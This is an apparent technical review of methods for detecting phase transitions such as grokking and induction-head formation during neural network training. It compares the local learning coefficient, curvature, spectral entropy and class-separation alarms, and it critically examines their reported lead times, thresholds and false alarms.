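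Cullen and colleagues describe the full connection between Bayesian learning and gradient-based training as an open problem. There is some reason to expect a connection, because noise from small training batches can make gradient descent behave roughly like sampling from a Bayesian distribution. There is also some direct evidence. According to Hoogland and colleagues, Zhongtian Chen and others found in 2023 that small autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct their input, switch rapidly between ways of encoding data under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and that the estimated LLC changes suddenly when they switch. But even if the connection holds more widely, the critical sample size would not give the training step at which a transition happens.

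### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can map the low-loss region of a real network, which may have millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the checkpoint and seeing how much worse they are:

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights.
2. Take many small steps. Each one combines a step down the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and some random noise.
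3. Average the loss over the points visited, and subtract the loss at the checkpoint.
4. Multiply this average excess loss by nβ. The setting β, called the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the loss affects the sampler compared with the noise. In theory the best value is 1/log n.

The one-weight examples show why the last step gives the right number. Without the pull towards the checkpoint, the sampler visits each value of w with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the two LLCs. In general, the easier it is to move away from the checkpoint without increasing the loss, the lower the estimate.

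Using random batches makes the sampling fast but removes the mathematical guarantee that it is unbiased. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested how much this matters. In a small network, their estimates agreed almost exactly with those from a slower method that uses all the data at every step. They also tested deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because the true coefficients of these networks can be calculated. The estimates matched these true values for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

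For most other networks, no one knows the true LLC, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks. They compared versions of ResNet18, a network that classifies images, trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum (how far earlier steps carry over into the next one). Most runs reached a training loss of zero, so training loss could not distinguish them, but the settings that gave a lower LLC also gave higher test accuracy.

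A more basic problem with using the estimator during training is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The sampler may then move to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. If it samples enough of them, the average excess loss becomes negative, and so does the estimate, although a true LLC is always positive. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by making the pull towards the checkpoint strong enough. They consider it an open question why this works, and speculate that the sampler may in effect be measuring a different loss surface, on which the current weights are at a minimum.

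The sampler's settings also need tuning. Hoogland and colleagues found that estimates can diverge if the gradient term is too strong or fail to settle if the steps are too small, and that the sampler can drift to a better solution if the pull back to the checkpoint is too weak. Settings that work on the finished network can fail at earlier checkpoints. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports using a 5 × 5 grid search to choose the settings for a grokking experiment on addition modulo 53. Anyone using the LLC as an alarm would have to choose the settings before the checkpoints it would be used on existed.

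### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text, and estimated its LLC throughout training. They smoothed the resulting curve and looked for plateaus, where its slope was close to zero. These plateaus divided the run into five stages. They searched for matching changes in the network only after they had identified the stages.

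| Stage | Training steps | Main change they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Starts using word order and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins in-context learning |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | No significant change found |

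The evidence for the first four stages is fairly specific. Around the end of LM1, the network's score for matching the frequencies of token pairs was within 0.3 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) of the best possible. Deleting its information about word order made almost no difference before LM2 and then became increasingly harmful. The induction circuit formed over LM3 and LM4.

Repeating the training with five different random seeds produced the first four stages every time. In three of the five runs, the procedure also split LM5 in two, although the estimates are noisy that late in training.

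The method therefore picked out the part of training in which induction heads formed, without using any knowledge of them, which is an advantage over excluded loss. The loss curve was less useful because the boundaries between the language model's stages are hard to see in it. But Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that where the method places a boundary can depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the cut-off for a flat slope, and whether one measures the slope against training time or its logarithm.

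The method's false alarm rate is harder to estimate. Splitting LM5 might reflect noise, or a change in the network that nobody has identified. With a measure designed for one known mechanism, researchers can check whether that mechanism appeared. The LLC responds to changes of any kind, so they would have to rule out every significant change to show that an alarm was false. The method is also likely to miss smaller changes, since Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale ones, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus.

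In LM3, the LLC started to fall around step 6,500, about 2,000 steps before the stage in which the induction heads formed. That timing looks promising for early warning, but a more specific measure moved earlier. By comparing the heads' weights, Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that would later make up the induction circuit were already beginning to read from and write to the same part of the network's internal state during LM2. At that point, neither the heads' attention patterns nor the model's outputs showed any measurable sign of the circuit. The LLC's fall also gave no indication that in-context learning was coming. And the researchers drew the boundary on the completed curve, so someone watching the run would have had to wait until the curve had clearly turned before calling it a plateau.

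### Refined LLCs for parts of a network

A single LLC for the whole network cannot show which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with two variants, tested on the same kind of two-layer language model. A weight-refined LLC lets the sampler change only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. A data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the full training mix. Researchers can also combine the two.

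The weight-refined curves of the different heads looked similar early in training. They later separated, and heads with the same function ended up with curves of a similar shape. When Wang and colleagues used an algorithm to group the curves by shape alone, the groups matched a classification based on what the heads did. Heads with simple functions, such as continuing a repeated pattern, finished with lower values than heads that had memorized many common combinations of tokens.

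Measuring the LLC on a specific kind of data can reveal differences between heads that refining it by weights alone does not. Two induction heads had almost identical weight-refined LLCs at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would specialize in patterns common in code, then found that disabling it did the most harm on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

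Wang and colleagues also used the measure to find a mechanism they had not known about. They calculated each head's LLC on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the patterns that such a small model can predict. From about LM3 onwards, the values for some memorizing heads in the first layer fell relative to their values on ordinary text. The researchers guessed that these heads were giving up simple combinations of tokens in order to pass information to heads in the second layer. They tested this on nested brackets by disrupting only what the first-layer heads passed to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. The disruption increased the loss from the point in training at which they expected the change of role, which confirmed their guess.

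Wang and colleagues think a head with a higher estimate probably has a higher refined LLC, but they do not claim to know the true value for any of these heads. Studying a change this way also requires choosing the component and the data, which loses some of the generality that made the ordinary LLC attractive.

### A lower LLC can mean worse generalization elsewhere

In the ResNet18 experiments, a lower LLC accompanied better test accuracy, but results from two other kinds of network show that a falling LLC is not always a good sign.

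The first is the other transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied, which had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context regression. Each sequence contained pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule plus some noise, and the rule changed from one sequence to the next. To predict the next output, the network had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs.

The LLC again divided training into five stages. In the first thousand steps, the network learned to always predict zero, which is the best guess without using the earlier pairs. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to infer the rule. Over the next two stages, which lasted until step 320,000, the LLC fell substantially. Performance on typical sequences kept improving, but the network got worse at inferring the rule when inputs were much larger than usual. So the LLC changed along with the network's behaviour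 on off-distribution inputs, and an ordinary test set would not have revealed that change in behaviour.

Hoogland and colleagues suggest a partial explanation for the fall in the LLC. During these two stages, many of the weights that rescale the network's final internal values went to zero, so its output depended on only a few of those values. This made the output insensitive to many other weights, which would lower the LLC. They have no complete theory of such falls, because in the standard example of a Bayesian switch the LLC rises in exchange for a lower loss. Measures based on the Hessian did worse on this network, missing three of its four stage boundaries.

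Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found something similar in one-layer networks that sorted lists of ten numbers. At first the two attention heads in each network handled overlapping ranges of numbers, and later they divided the numbers between them. The LLC fell as they did so, even without weight decay, which suggests that dividing the numbers was a simpler solution and that training could find it without explicit pressure towards small weights.

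Urdshals and Urdshals trained one network on lists with an average gap of about 4.7 between neighbouring numbers after sorting, and another on lists with an average gap of about 2.2. They tested each network on both kinds of list. In the network trained on the smaller gaps, the LLC kept falling after the heads had begun to divide the numbers between them, while the loss on lists with larger gaps rose. They suggest that this network was learning a simpler solution specialized to closely spaced numbers.

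The definition of the LLC helps explain why simplification can have this effect. The usual LLC depends on the loss over the training distribution, so a weight that matters only for other inputs contributes nothing to it. Training can discard such a weight and reach a simpler solution by this measure, even though the network now handles those inputs badly. A fall in the LLC may be worth investigating as a possible sign of a change in generalization strategy, but it does not show whether the new strategy is better. A data-refined LLC could include the other inputs if someone knew which ones to choose.

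The list-sorting networks also give reason for caution in interpreting the timing of a fall in the LLC. Urdshals and Urdshals saw a slight fall even in a network with one head, which had no second head to share the work with. They decided where stages began partly by eye, using the heads' internal patterns as well as the LLC. If they had relied only on the peaks and troughs of their measures, they would have missed the stage in which the two heads overlapped.

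### Whether the LLC moves first in grokking

Grokking should be a favourable case for the LLC, because the network replaces one solution that fits the training data with another. Cullen and colleagues tested the LLC on two-layer networks learning addition modulo 53. Each network had 1,024 hidden neurons, which square their total input. They ran the experiment with 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone.

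The networks soon memorized their training examples. While training accuracy stayed almost constant, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell, and accuracy on unseen examples increased sharply. This fits the idea that the networks moved from a complicated memorizing solution to a simpler one that generalizes. Cullen and colleagues note that Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had reported similar curves in 2023.

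The study's theoretical results are less conclusive. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of different solutions in these networks, where p is the modulus and K is the number of hidden neurons. A memorizing solution has an LLC of at most pK/2, and the reference value for a generalizing solution is K(3p − 1)/2. Their explanation requires the generalizing solution to have the lower LLC, but with p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give at most 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for generalizing. The two numbers are not directly comparable, though. The memorizing formula treats the hidden neurons' input weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. The generalizing value assumes a generic solution, and a network whose neurons duplicate one another could have a much lower LLC. The evidence that generalization brings a lower LLC therefore comes from the measured curves, not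 the formulas.

For early warning, timing matters more than the size of the fall. The LLC peaked before accuracy rose on unseen examples, but Cullen and colleagues report that its curve closely mirrored the loss on those examples, so plotting the test loss would have given much the same information. Their plots show averages over 100 seeds, which could hide a short lead in individual runs, but the averages don't suggest a lead as long as the one excluded loss had in the addition network.

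The LLC also had little advantage over curvature before the transition. Cullen and colleagues plotted the trace of the Hessian, which measures total curvature, and it followed the LLC closely until the end of grokking. The two separated only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature rose. The LLC's extra information about degeneracy therefore came too late to help predict grokking, although in the regression network it had revealed boundaries that curvature missed.

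Estimating the LLC also takes a lot of computing time. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on a single A100 graphics processor for the checkpoints of their 3-million-parameter language model, although they later reduced this to about two hours per run on Google's TPU processors by sampling less. They found that the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, even the faster version would take about 2,000 processor-hours for a model with 3 billion parameters.

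These experiments also haven't shown that changes in the LLC and changes in the network are causally linked, as Nanda and colleagues require of a progress measure. The LLC describes the loss around the weights as a whole, so researchers can't test the link by deleting one part of the network, as they could with the key frequencies. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work. One possible test would be to change how strongly training favours degenerate solutions and see whether the transition moves. The ResNet18 runs come closest to this, since the training settings changed both the LLC and test accuracy, but those settings could have affected each separately.

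The LLC's most distinctive practical advantage in grokking is that researchers can estimate it without test examples. That could be valuable for learned goals, which are hard to test for. However, all these networks learned from examples with fixed correct answers, unlike agents in gridworlds or video games, whose actions affect the data they later learn from.

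## Warning signals that need no knowledge of the final mechanism

Estimating an LLC takes a lot of computation, and in grokking its curve closely followed the test loss. In 2026 several researchers proposed statistics that need less computation, each with a rule for when to raise an alarm. A researcher could apply such a rule to a new run without knowing which algorithm the network will end up using, so these signals could be used prospectively, unlike restricted loss. In runs that grok, they usually change before test accuracy reaches its target. There is much less evidence that they avoid false alarms in runs that never generalize, and some evidence that they raise them.

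All of these papers are preprints, and none lists a journal or conference that has reviewed it. The lead times below come only from the group or author who proposed each signal.

### Curvature measured from the order of two updates

Suppose a network takes one training step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B. If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere nearby, taking the steps in the opposite order would lead to the same weights. If the slope varies, the first step alters the gradient that the second step uses, and the order matters. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures this difference with the commutator defect:

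D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB denotes the weights after a step on A and then B, and θ_BA denotes the weights after the reverse order. g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting weights, and η is the step size. Double bars denote a vector's length. Xu computes D for nine pairs of batches and takes the median.

For example, suppose a network has one weight w, with loss w²/2 on batch A and (w − 1)²/2 on batch B, and the step size is 0.1. Starting from w = 2, training on A then B gives w = 1.72, and training on B then A gives 1.71, a difference of 0.01. The A and B steps taken from w = 2 have lengths 0.2 and 0.1, so D, the difference divided by the product of these lengths, is 0.5. Starting from w = 1.1, the difference is still 0.01, but the step lengths are 0.11 and 0.01, so D is about 9.1.

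Both losses have the same curvature everywhere, yet D grew 18-fold because the gradients shrank. Gradients also shrink when a network memorizes its training data, so a rising D alone does not show that the loss has become more curved or that the network is about to generalize.

Xu trained small two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, using half of each table. The alarm went off when D exceeded both ten times its early value and 20. The models grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b². Over three seeds of each, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with an average lead of 1,117 steps. That lead is a substantial share of training, since these runs took only about 1,900 to 3,400 steps to reach 90%.

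To test for a causal link, Xu weakened the part of each gradient that lay outside the main directions in which the weights had been moving. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, whereas the same treatment with random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps. Removing that part completely prevented grokking in all 12 runs, but so did confining training to an equally small set of random directions, so that result is less informative. Xu also increased D artificially in modular arithmetic by pushing the weights along θ_AB − θ_BA, but this did not change when the networks generalized in any of 27 runs.

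*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) then applied the same alarm rule to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of opening and closing brackets and outputs the nesting depth at each position. The alarm preceded generalization in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalized and never went off in the remaining run. For Dyck, the alarm preceded generalization in all 15 runs that generalized, according to the run-by-run results, although the accompanying text gives the number as 14.

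The leads ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps, but they depend heavily on how generalization is defined. In one Dyck run, the alarm came at step 200. If generalization means reaching 98% test accuracy and staying there for three evaluations, it happened at step 2,900, giving a lead of 2,700 steps. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu uses the first step with at least 95% accuracy, which for the same seed and learning rate was step 600, giving a lead of only 400 steps.

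Xu also fitted a formula relating the lead to the step at which a run generalizes, t. For SCAN it is

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

and it explains 99% of the variation. Xu suggests that, after an alarm, this makes the time of generalization predictable. But the formula requires t, which is the quantity a forecaster is trying to find. The close fit is also unsurprising. The SCAN alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalization came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000, so in the slower runs the lead is almost the same number as t. For the slowest run, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, longer than the 115,000 steps the network took to generalize.

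In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one network generalized 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500 steps later.

The causal evidence also varied with the task. On Dyck, a single push that increased D cut the time to generalization from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented generalization within the training budget, while milder noise seemed to help. Xu reports a 32% improvement over the fastest ordinary run from the milder noise, but the step counts given, about 8,500 against 9,500, work out to only about 11%.

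### Spectral entropy

A network that has found a regular structure in its task may need fewer independent directions to represent its inputs. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure this in the activations just before the output layer:

1. Run a fixed set of 512 training examples through the network and record these activations.
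2. Compute their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together.
3. Find the eigenvalues of this matrix, which are the variances along a set of independent directions, and divide each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, −Σ p log p, and divide it by log d, where d is the number of activations.

The result is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it is all in one direction.

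Suppose a layer has only two activations, each with a variance of 5, and their covariance is c. Their covariance matrix has 5 on the diagonal and c elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 5 + c and 5 − c.

| Covariance c | Eigenvalues | Shares | Entropy | Entropy divided by log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.72 |
| 4.5 | 9.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.29 |

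The total variance is 10 in every row, and only its distribution changes. Spectral entropy depends only on that distribution, so multiplying all the activations by the same number would not change the entropy.

Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, using ten random seeds. Spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, after an average of 14,360 steps. With 128 activations, this is like going from 44 equally strong directions to 19.

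An alarm triggered when entropy drops by more than 0.05 over five evaluations, each 200 steps apart, preceded generalization in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps. According to the abstract, this lead is instead the time between entropy crossing a critical threshold of 0.609, which every run did, and generalization. The detailed results do not support this, because 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalization, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since entropy was falling, a run that generalized at 0.654 could not already have fallen below 0.609.

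They also forecast the remaining training time from the gap between the current entropy and 0.609. They measured the reported error of about 4% one step before generalization, when a forecast is no longer useful. Over the whole period before generalization, the gap explains about 54% of the variation in remaining time, and they estimate that 95% of forecasts fall within 6,000 steps of the actual value.

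Truong and colleagues' intervention is more convincing than their forecast. During training, they replaced each example's activations with a blend of 90% its own and 10% another example's, which kept the entropy from falling as it normally would. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average (p = 0.044). They then ran 30 seeds in which they also rescaled the weights to match their overall size in ordinary training. Of these networks, 28 generalized, on average 8,304 steps later than the ordinary ones, which suggests that a change in weight size did not cause the delay. But blending also gives the output layer less accurate inputs, which could slow learning regardless of entropy. They acknowledge that they have not ruled out such side effects.

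Spectral entropy also passed a partial check against a known mechanism. As entropy fell, the main directions of activation increasingly matched waves in the sum a + b, as expected from the addition algorithm. The correlation between entropy and this match averaged −0.82 over five runs. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will show some correlation, so a stronger test is whether these two stop changing together when a network does not generalize.

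### Separation of answers and the role of the final layer

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes a signal based on how well the network separates inputs with different correct answers. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) is computed on held-out examples and, like spectral entropy, uses the activations just before the output layer. Examples with the same correct answer form a class, and the average of their activations is its centre. ILDR is the average squared distance between pairs of centres, divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own centre.

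If the average squared distance is 8 between centres and 4 between examples and their own centre, ILDR is 2. If the examples then move closer to their centres, so that the 4 falls to 1, ILDR rises to 8 even though the centres have not moved. Golwala's alarm goes off when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, with an average lead of 950. Much of this lead may not be advance warning, because accuracy has to start climbing well before it reaches 95%. In five other runs, Golwala recorded accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. It was about 7% in one run, between 31% and 37% in three, and 99% in the other. Chance is about 1%, so in four of the five runs someone watching the ordinary accuracy curve would have seen a clear change by then.

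The activations could still plausibly improve before the answers do, because the final layer may make poor use of them. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divide a network into a representation, everything up to the last layer's inputs, and a readout, the final layer that turns those inputs into scores for the possible answers. At each checkpoint, they fit a new final layer, called a linear probe, to the same activations and training examples, with regularization. If the probe does much better than the network on test examples, the representation already supports good answers and the network's readout is limiting its accuracy.

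They also compute a critical dimension. They project the activations onto random subspaces of decreasing dimension and find the smallest dimension at which flat boundaries can still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means the classes are easier to separate. Unlike the Fourier measures of Nanda and colleagues, this measure requires only the correct answers, not knowledge of how the network computes them.

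Chou and colleagues studied modular addition, composition of permutations and sparse parity. They found that the representation improved gradually before grokking, while the readout adapted faster and remained biased towards the training examples until the representation was good enough. They also examined a case of delayed generalization in handwritten digit recognition reported by Liu and colleagues. The unusual training set-up had degraded the representation early in training, and Chou and colleagues consider the apparent grokking an artefact. The accuracy curve alone would not have distinguished this case from gradual learning hidden by a biased readout.

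A simple model shows why an improving representation may not reveal when accuracy will rise. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a classifier with one useful input feature and many irrelevant ones that happen to help it fit the training examples. If θ is the contribution of the useful feature and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights on the irrelevant features, test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When θ is 0.8 and ‖w‖ is 1, accuracy is 79%. If ‖w‖ then shrinks to 0.49, accuracy rises to 95% even though θ has not changed. A signal that tracked only the useful feature would have levelled off before this improvement. In some settings of the model, weight decay is so strong that accuracy never reaches 95%.

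### Following features across checkpoints

Spectral entropy, ILDR and the commutator defect each reduce a network to a single number, which shows that something has changed but little about what. A sparse dictionary provides more detail. It is a long list of directions in a network's activations, learned so that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by looking at the inputs on which it is strong.

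Dictionaries fitted separately to two checkpoints generally contain different lists, which makes it hard to know whether a feature in one corresponds to a feature in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. For an input x, it calculates a single set of feature strengths f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and uses them to reconstruct the activations at every checkpoint c:

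activations at c ≈ b_c + f₁(x)d₁,c + f₂(x)d₂,c + …

All checkpoints share the same feature strengths, but the constant b_c and the directions d can differ between them. If a feature's direction has almost no length at early checkpoints and grows later, the feature formed in between. If the direction keeps its length but changes its angle, the network still has the feature but represents it differently.

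Researchers do not have to name the features before fitting a crosscoder, so this method could reveal an unexpected development. However, when a crosscoder is fitted to a complete series of checkpoints, the later checkpoints help determine which features it finds in the earlier ones. Its curves are therefore retrospective, however early a feature seems to appear. To use a crosscoder during training, researchers would have to refit it as new checkpoints arrived, then decide which of perhaps thousands of growing features warranted an alarm.

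### How the thresholds were chosen and whether they transfer

An alarm threshold chosen after looking at the results can always be made to fit them. Golwala was the most careful to avoid this, choosing the ILDR threshold on one separate seed and keeping it fixed in every later experiment. Xu chose the curvature rule for modular arithmetic and applied it unchanged to SCAN and Dyck, so those experiments are a fairer test than the arithmetic ones. The entropy value of 0.609, however, comes from the same ten runs it describes.

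Even a threshold fixed in advance can depend on the set-up it was chosen for. ILDR's alarm cannot go off before step 3,000, because it compares ILDR with its value at that step. When Golwala trained on 40% of the multiplication table, the network reached 95% test accuracy at step 3,000, and the alarm followed 500 steps later. Golwala thinks the alarm gave no early warning because the representation and the accuracy improve almost together when data are plentiful. That may be true, but the alarm could not have signalled any earlier change in ILDR.

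With the same threshold, ILDR gave a warning 400 steps before generalization on addition, 2,900 on division and 14,800 on composition of permutations, with one run for each task. The permutation result is hard to interpret because the overall size of the weights also gave a warning 12,600 steps ahead, although it had lagged behind generalization in all eight multiplication runs. The long lead may come from that run's slow progress rather than from a strength of ILDR.

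Changing the learning rate alone caused problems for the curvature signal. Xu reports that networks grokked the same four arithmetic operations at all six learning rates tested, with three seeds each, for 72 runs in total. Only 43 runs had a detectable onset that Xu could use to study lead times. Most of the other 29 were probably at the highest learning rates, where networks generalized within about a thousand steps. At the highest rate, D peaked at only about 20 to 60, barely above the fixed alarm minimum of 20.

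Spectral entropy had a similar problem with permutations. Its average value at generalization was 0.655, so an alarm set at 0.609 would typically have gone off too late. The rule based on a drop of 0.05 gave a warning in only five of the ten permutation runs, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the short time these networks took to generalize. They suggest using a short pilot run to find the threshold for a new task. That could work if researchers already know a network can learn the task, but the pilot run would itself have to grok.

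### Runs that never generalized

The signals look weakest in runs where the network fails to generalize.

Two of Xu's six arithmetic operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked, yet their commutator defects rose to 30 to 50 times the early value, well above the tenfold increase the alarm rule requires. With three seeds per operation, 12 runs generalized and six did not. If the alarm went off in all 18, it gave no information about which networks would generalize.

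A higher threshold would have separated the two groups, because D rose at least 513-fold in every run that grokked and at most 47-fold in those that didn't. But Xu notes that the curves overlap early in training, so the difference only shows later. Nobody has shown how much lead time a higher threshold, such as 100 times the early value, would give.

For SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the six networks generalized. To count false alarms, we would need to know how often D crossed the alarm threshold in those runs. Even if it never did, six runs would be weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since an alarm with a 39% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of not going off in any of them. Comparing networks with the same weight decay and different outcomes would be more useful, because a developer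 already knows whether a run uses weight decay.

Spectral entropy gave the clearest false alarm. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, on arithmetic modulo 41. Its spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, much further than in the transformers, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The network had concentrated its activations in a few directions that did not help with new examples. The network's match with the waves used by the addition algorithm never exceeded 0.052, so a measure based on the mechanism would have correctly stayed low.

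However, in the 30 runs with blended activations and rescaled weights, the two networks that failed to generalize also did not reach the entropy threshold within 50,000 steps. This limited evidence is consistent with Truong and colleagues' view that falling entropy is necessary but not sufficient for grokking in these transformers.

Golwala's experiments include no ordinary training runs that failed to generalize, so we cannot tell from them how often ILDR would rise in a network that was never going to generalize. In one test, Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth when the ILDR alarm went off, and two of three networks then failed to generalize within 20,000 steps. An alarm therefore does not guarantee generalization if training conditions change.

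### The July 2026 audit

A related problem is that researchers often measure a network's representation at the step where it generalizes and treat the result as a property of the finished solution. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, July 2026), an audit of this practice, tests whether the measurement has settled by then. Truong is also one of the spectral-entropy paper's two lead authors, so the audit is not an independent check on that work.

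The main metric was the effective rank of the embedding, which estimates how many directions the embedding substantially uses. In multilayer perceptrons learning modular arithmetic, the rank at generalization was three to five times its eventual value. Two networks with slightly different limits on the size of their weights had ranks of about 46 and 48 when Truong first measured them. After much longer training, one still had a rank of about 42, while the other had fallen to about 12. A researcher who stopped at generalization would have missed this difference.

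Transformers showed the same problem to a smaller degree, with typical overestimates of 1.3 to 1.5 times. Two other measures of how many directions matter, participation ratio and stable rank, were also still changing at the moment of generalization, so none of these metrics is reliable as a single reading taken then. They remain usable if researchers follow them until they level off, and Truong provides a procedure for checking that they have. It rejects runs that are too short, excludes networks that did not fully generalize, and tests whether an apparent final value is still changing.

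The audit did not test the alarms based on curvature, ILDR or spectral entropy, so it isn't evidence for or against using them as early warnings. It does affect how we should interpret the entropy value of 0.609. In all ten of the original addition runs, entropy kept falling after generalization, by another 0.039 on average, so 0.609 is a point on a continuing decline.

The timing of compression also depended on the architecture. In one transformer, 87% of the eventual fall in effective rank had happened by the time the model generalized. Adding only layer normalization, which rescales activations, reduced this to 25%. An alarm based on compression could therefore come early in one network and too late in another that learns the same task.

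## The case that finer behavioural measurement shows the same change

Xu, Golwala, and Truong and colleagues all measured their lead times up to the step at which test accuracy reached a target between 90% and 99%, which happens late in the process. In Power and colleagues' division run, the test loss began to fall about 900,000 steps before accuracy came close to 100%. By the same standard, the start of that fall would count as an early warning, and it can be seen without looking inside the network.

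The behavioural view is that many internal signals look early only because researchers compare them with a coarse measure such as accuracy. If so, a finer measure of the network's answers would show the same change at about the same time as the internal signals.

### How a coarse metric produces a jump

The best-known version of this argument is about model size rather than training time. Large language models sometimes have abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that smaller models of the same design seem to lack completely. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that these jumps in ability come mainly from how researchers score the answers.

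Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The expected number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p).

| Per-token accuracy | Whole-answer accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
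| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts whole-answer accuracy from 11% to 60%. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8, twice as large an improvement, adds only about 11 points. A small test makes the jump look sharper. With 100 questions, a model in the top row has about a 91% chance of getting none right, so it would seem to have no ability. The tokens of a real answer aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that real scores roughly follow this pattern.

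"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When scored by edit distance, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

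Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the jumps that another researcher had identified there appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

Scoring only the model's most probable answer can make accuracy jump even when the answer is a single token. In an example from Zhao, the right answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question, but accuracy stays at zero because one wrong answer is still slightly more likely. Continuous measures such as the loss and the answer margin would show this improvement. The answer margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one, and here it would rise to just below zero.

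Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one network. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, notes that some jumps remain even with a continuous metric, for example when runs that differ only in random seed fall into two separate groups. Averaging such runs can give a smooth curve even if no single run improved smoothly.

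### Hidden progress in a network's outputs

In grokking, measuring loss instead of accuracy does not remove the plateau. The test loss can stay flat, as in Nanda and colleagues' addition network, or rise, as in Power and colleagues' division run.

But the test loss can also hide progress. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the wrong one leads the right one by 1 in score, which gives a loss of 1.31. Further training narrows the gap to 0.6 but also doubles every score, so the final gap is 1.2 and the loss rises to 1.46. When a network becomes more confident overall, its loss on each mistake grows, which can outweigh its progress toward the right answer.

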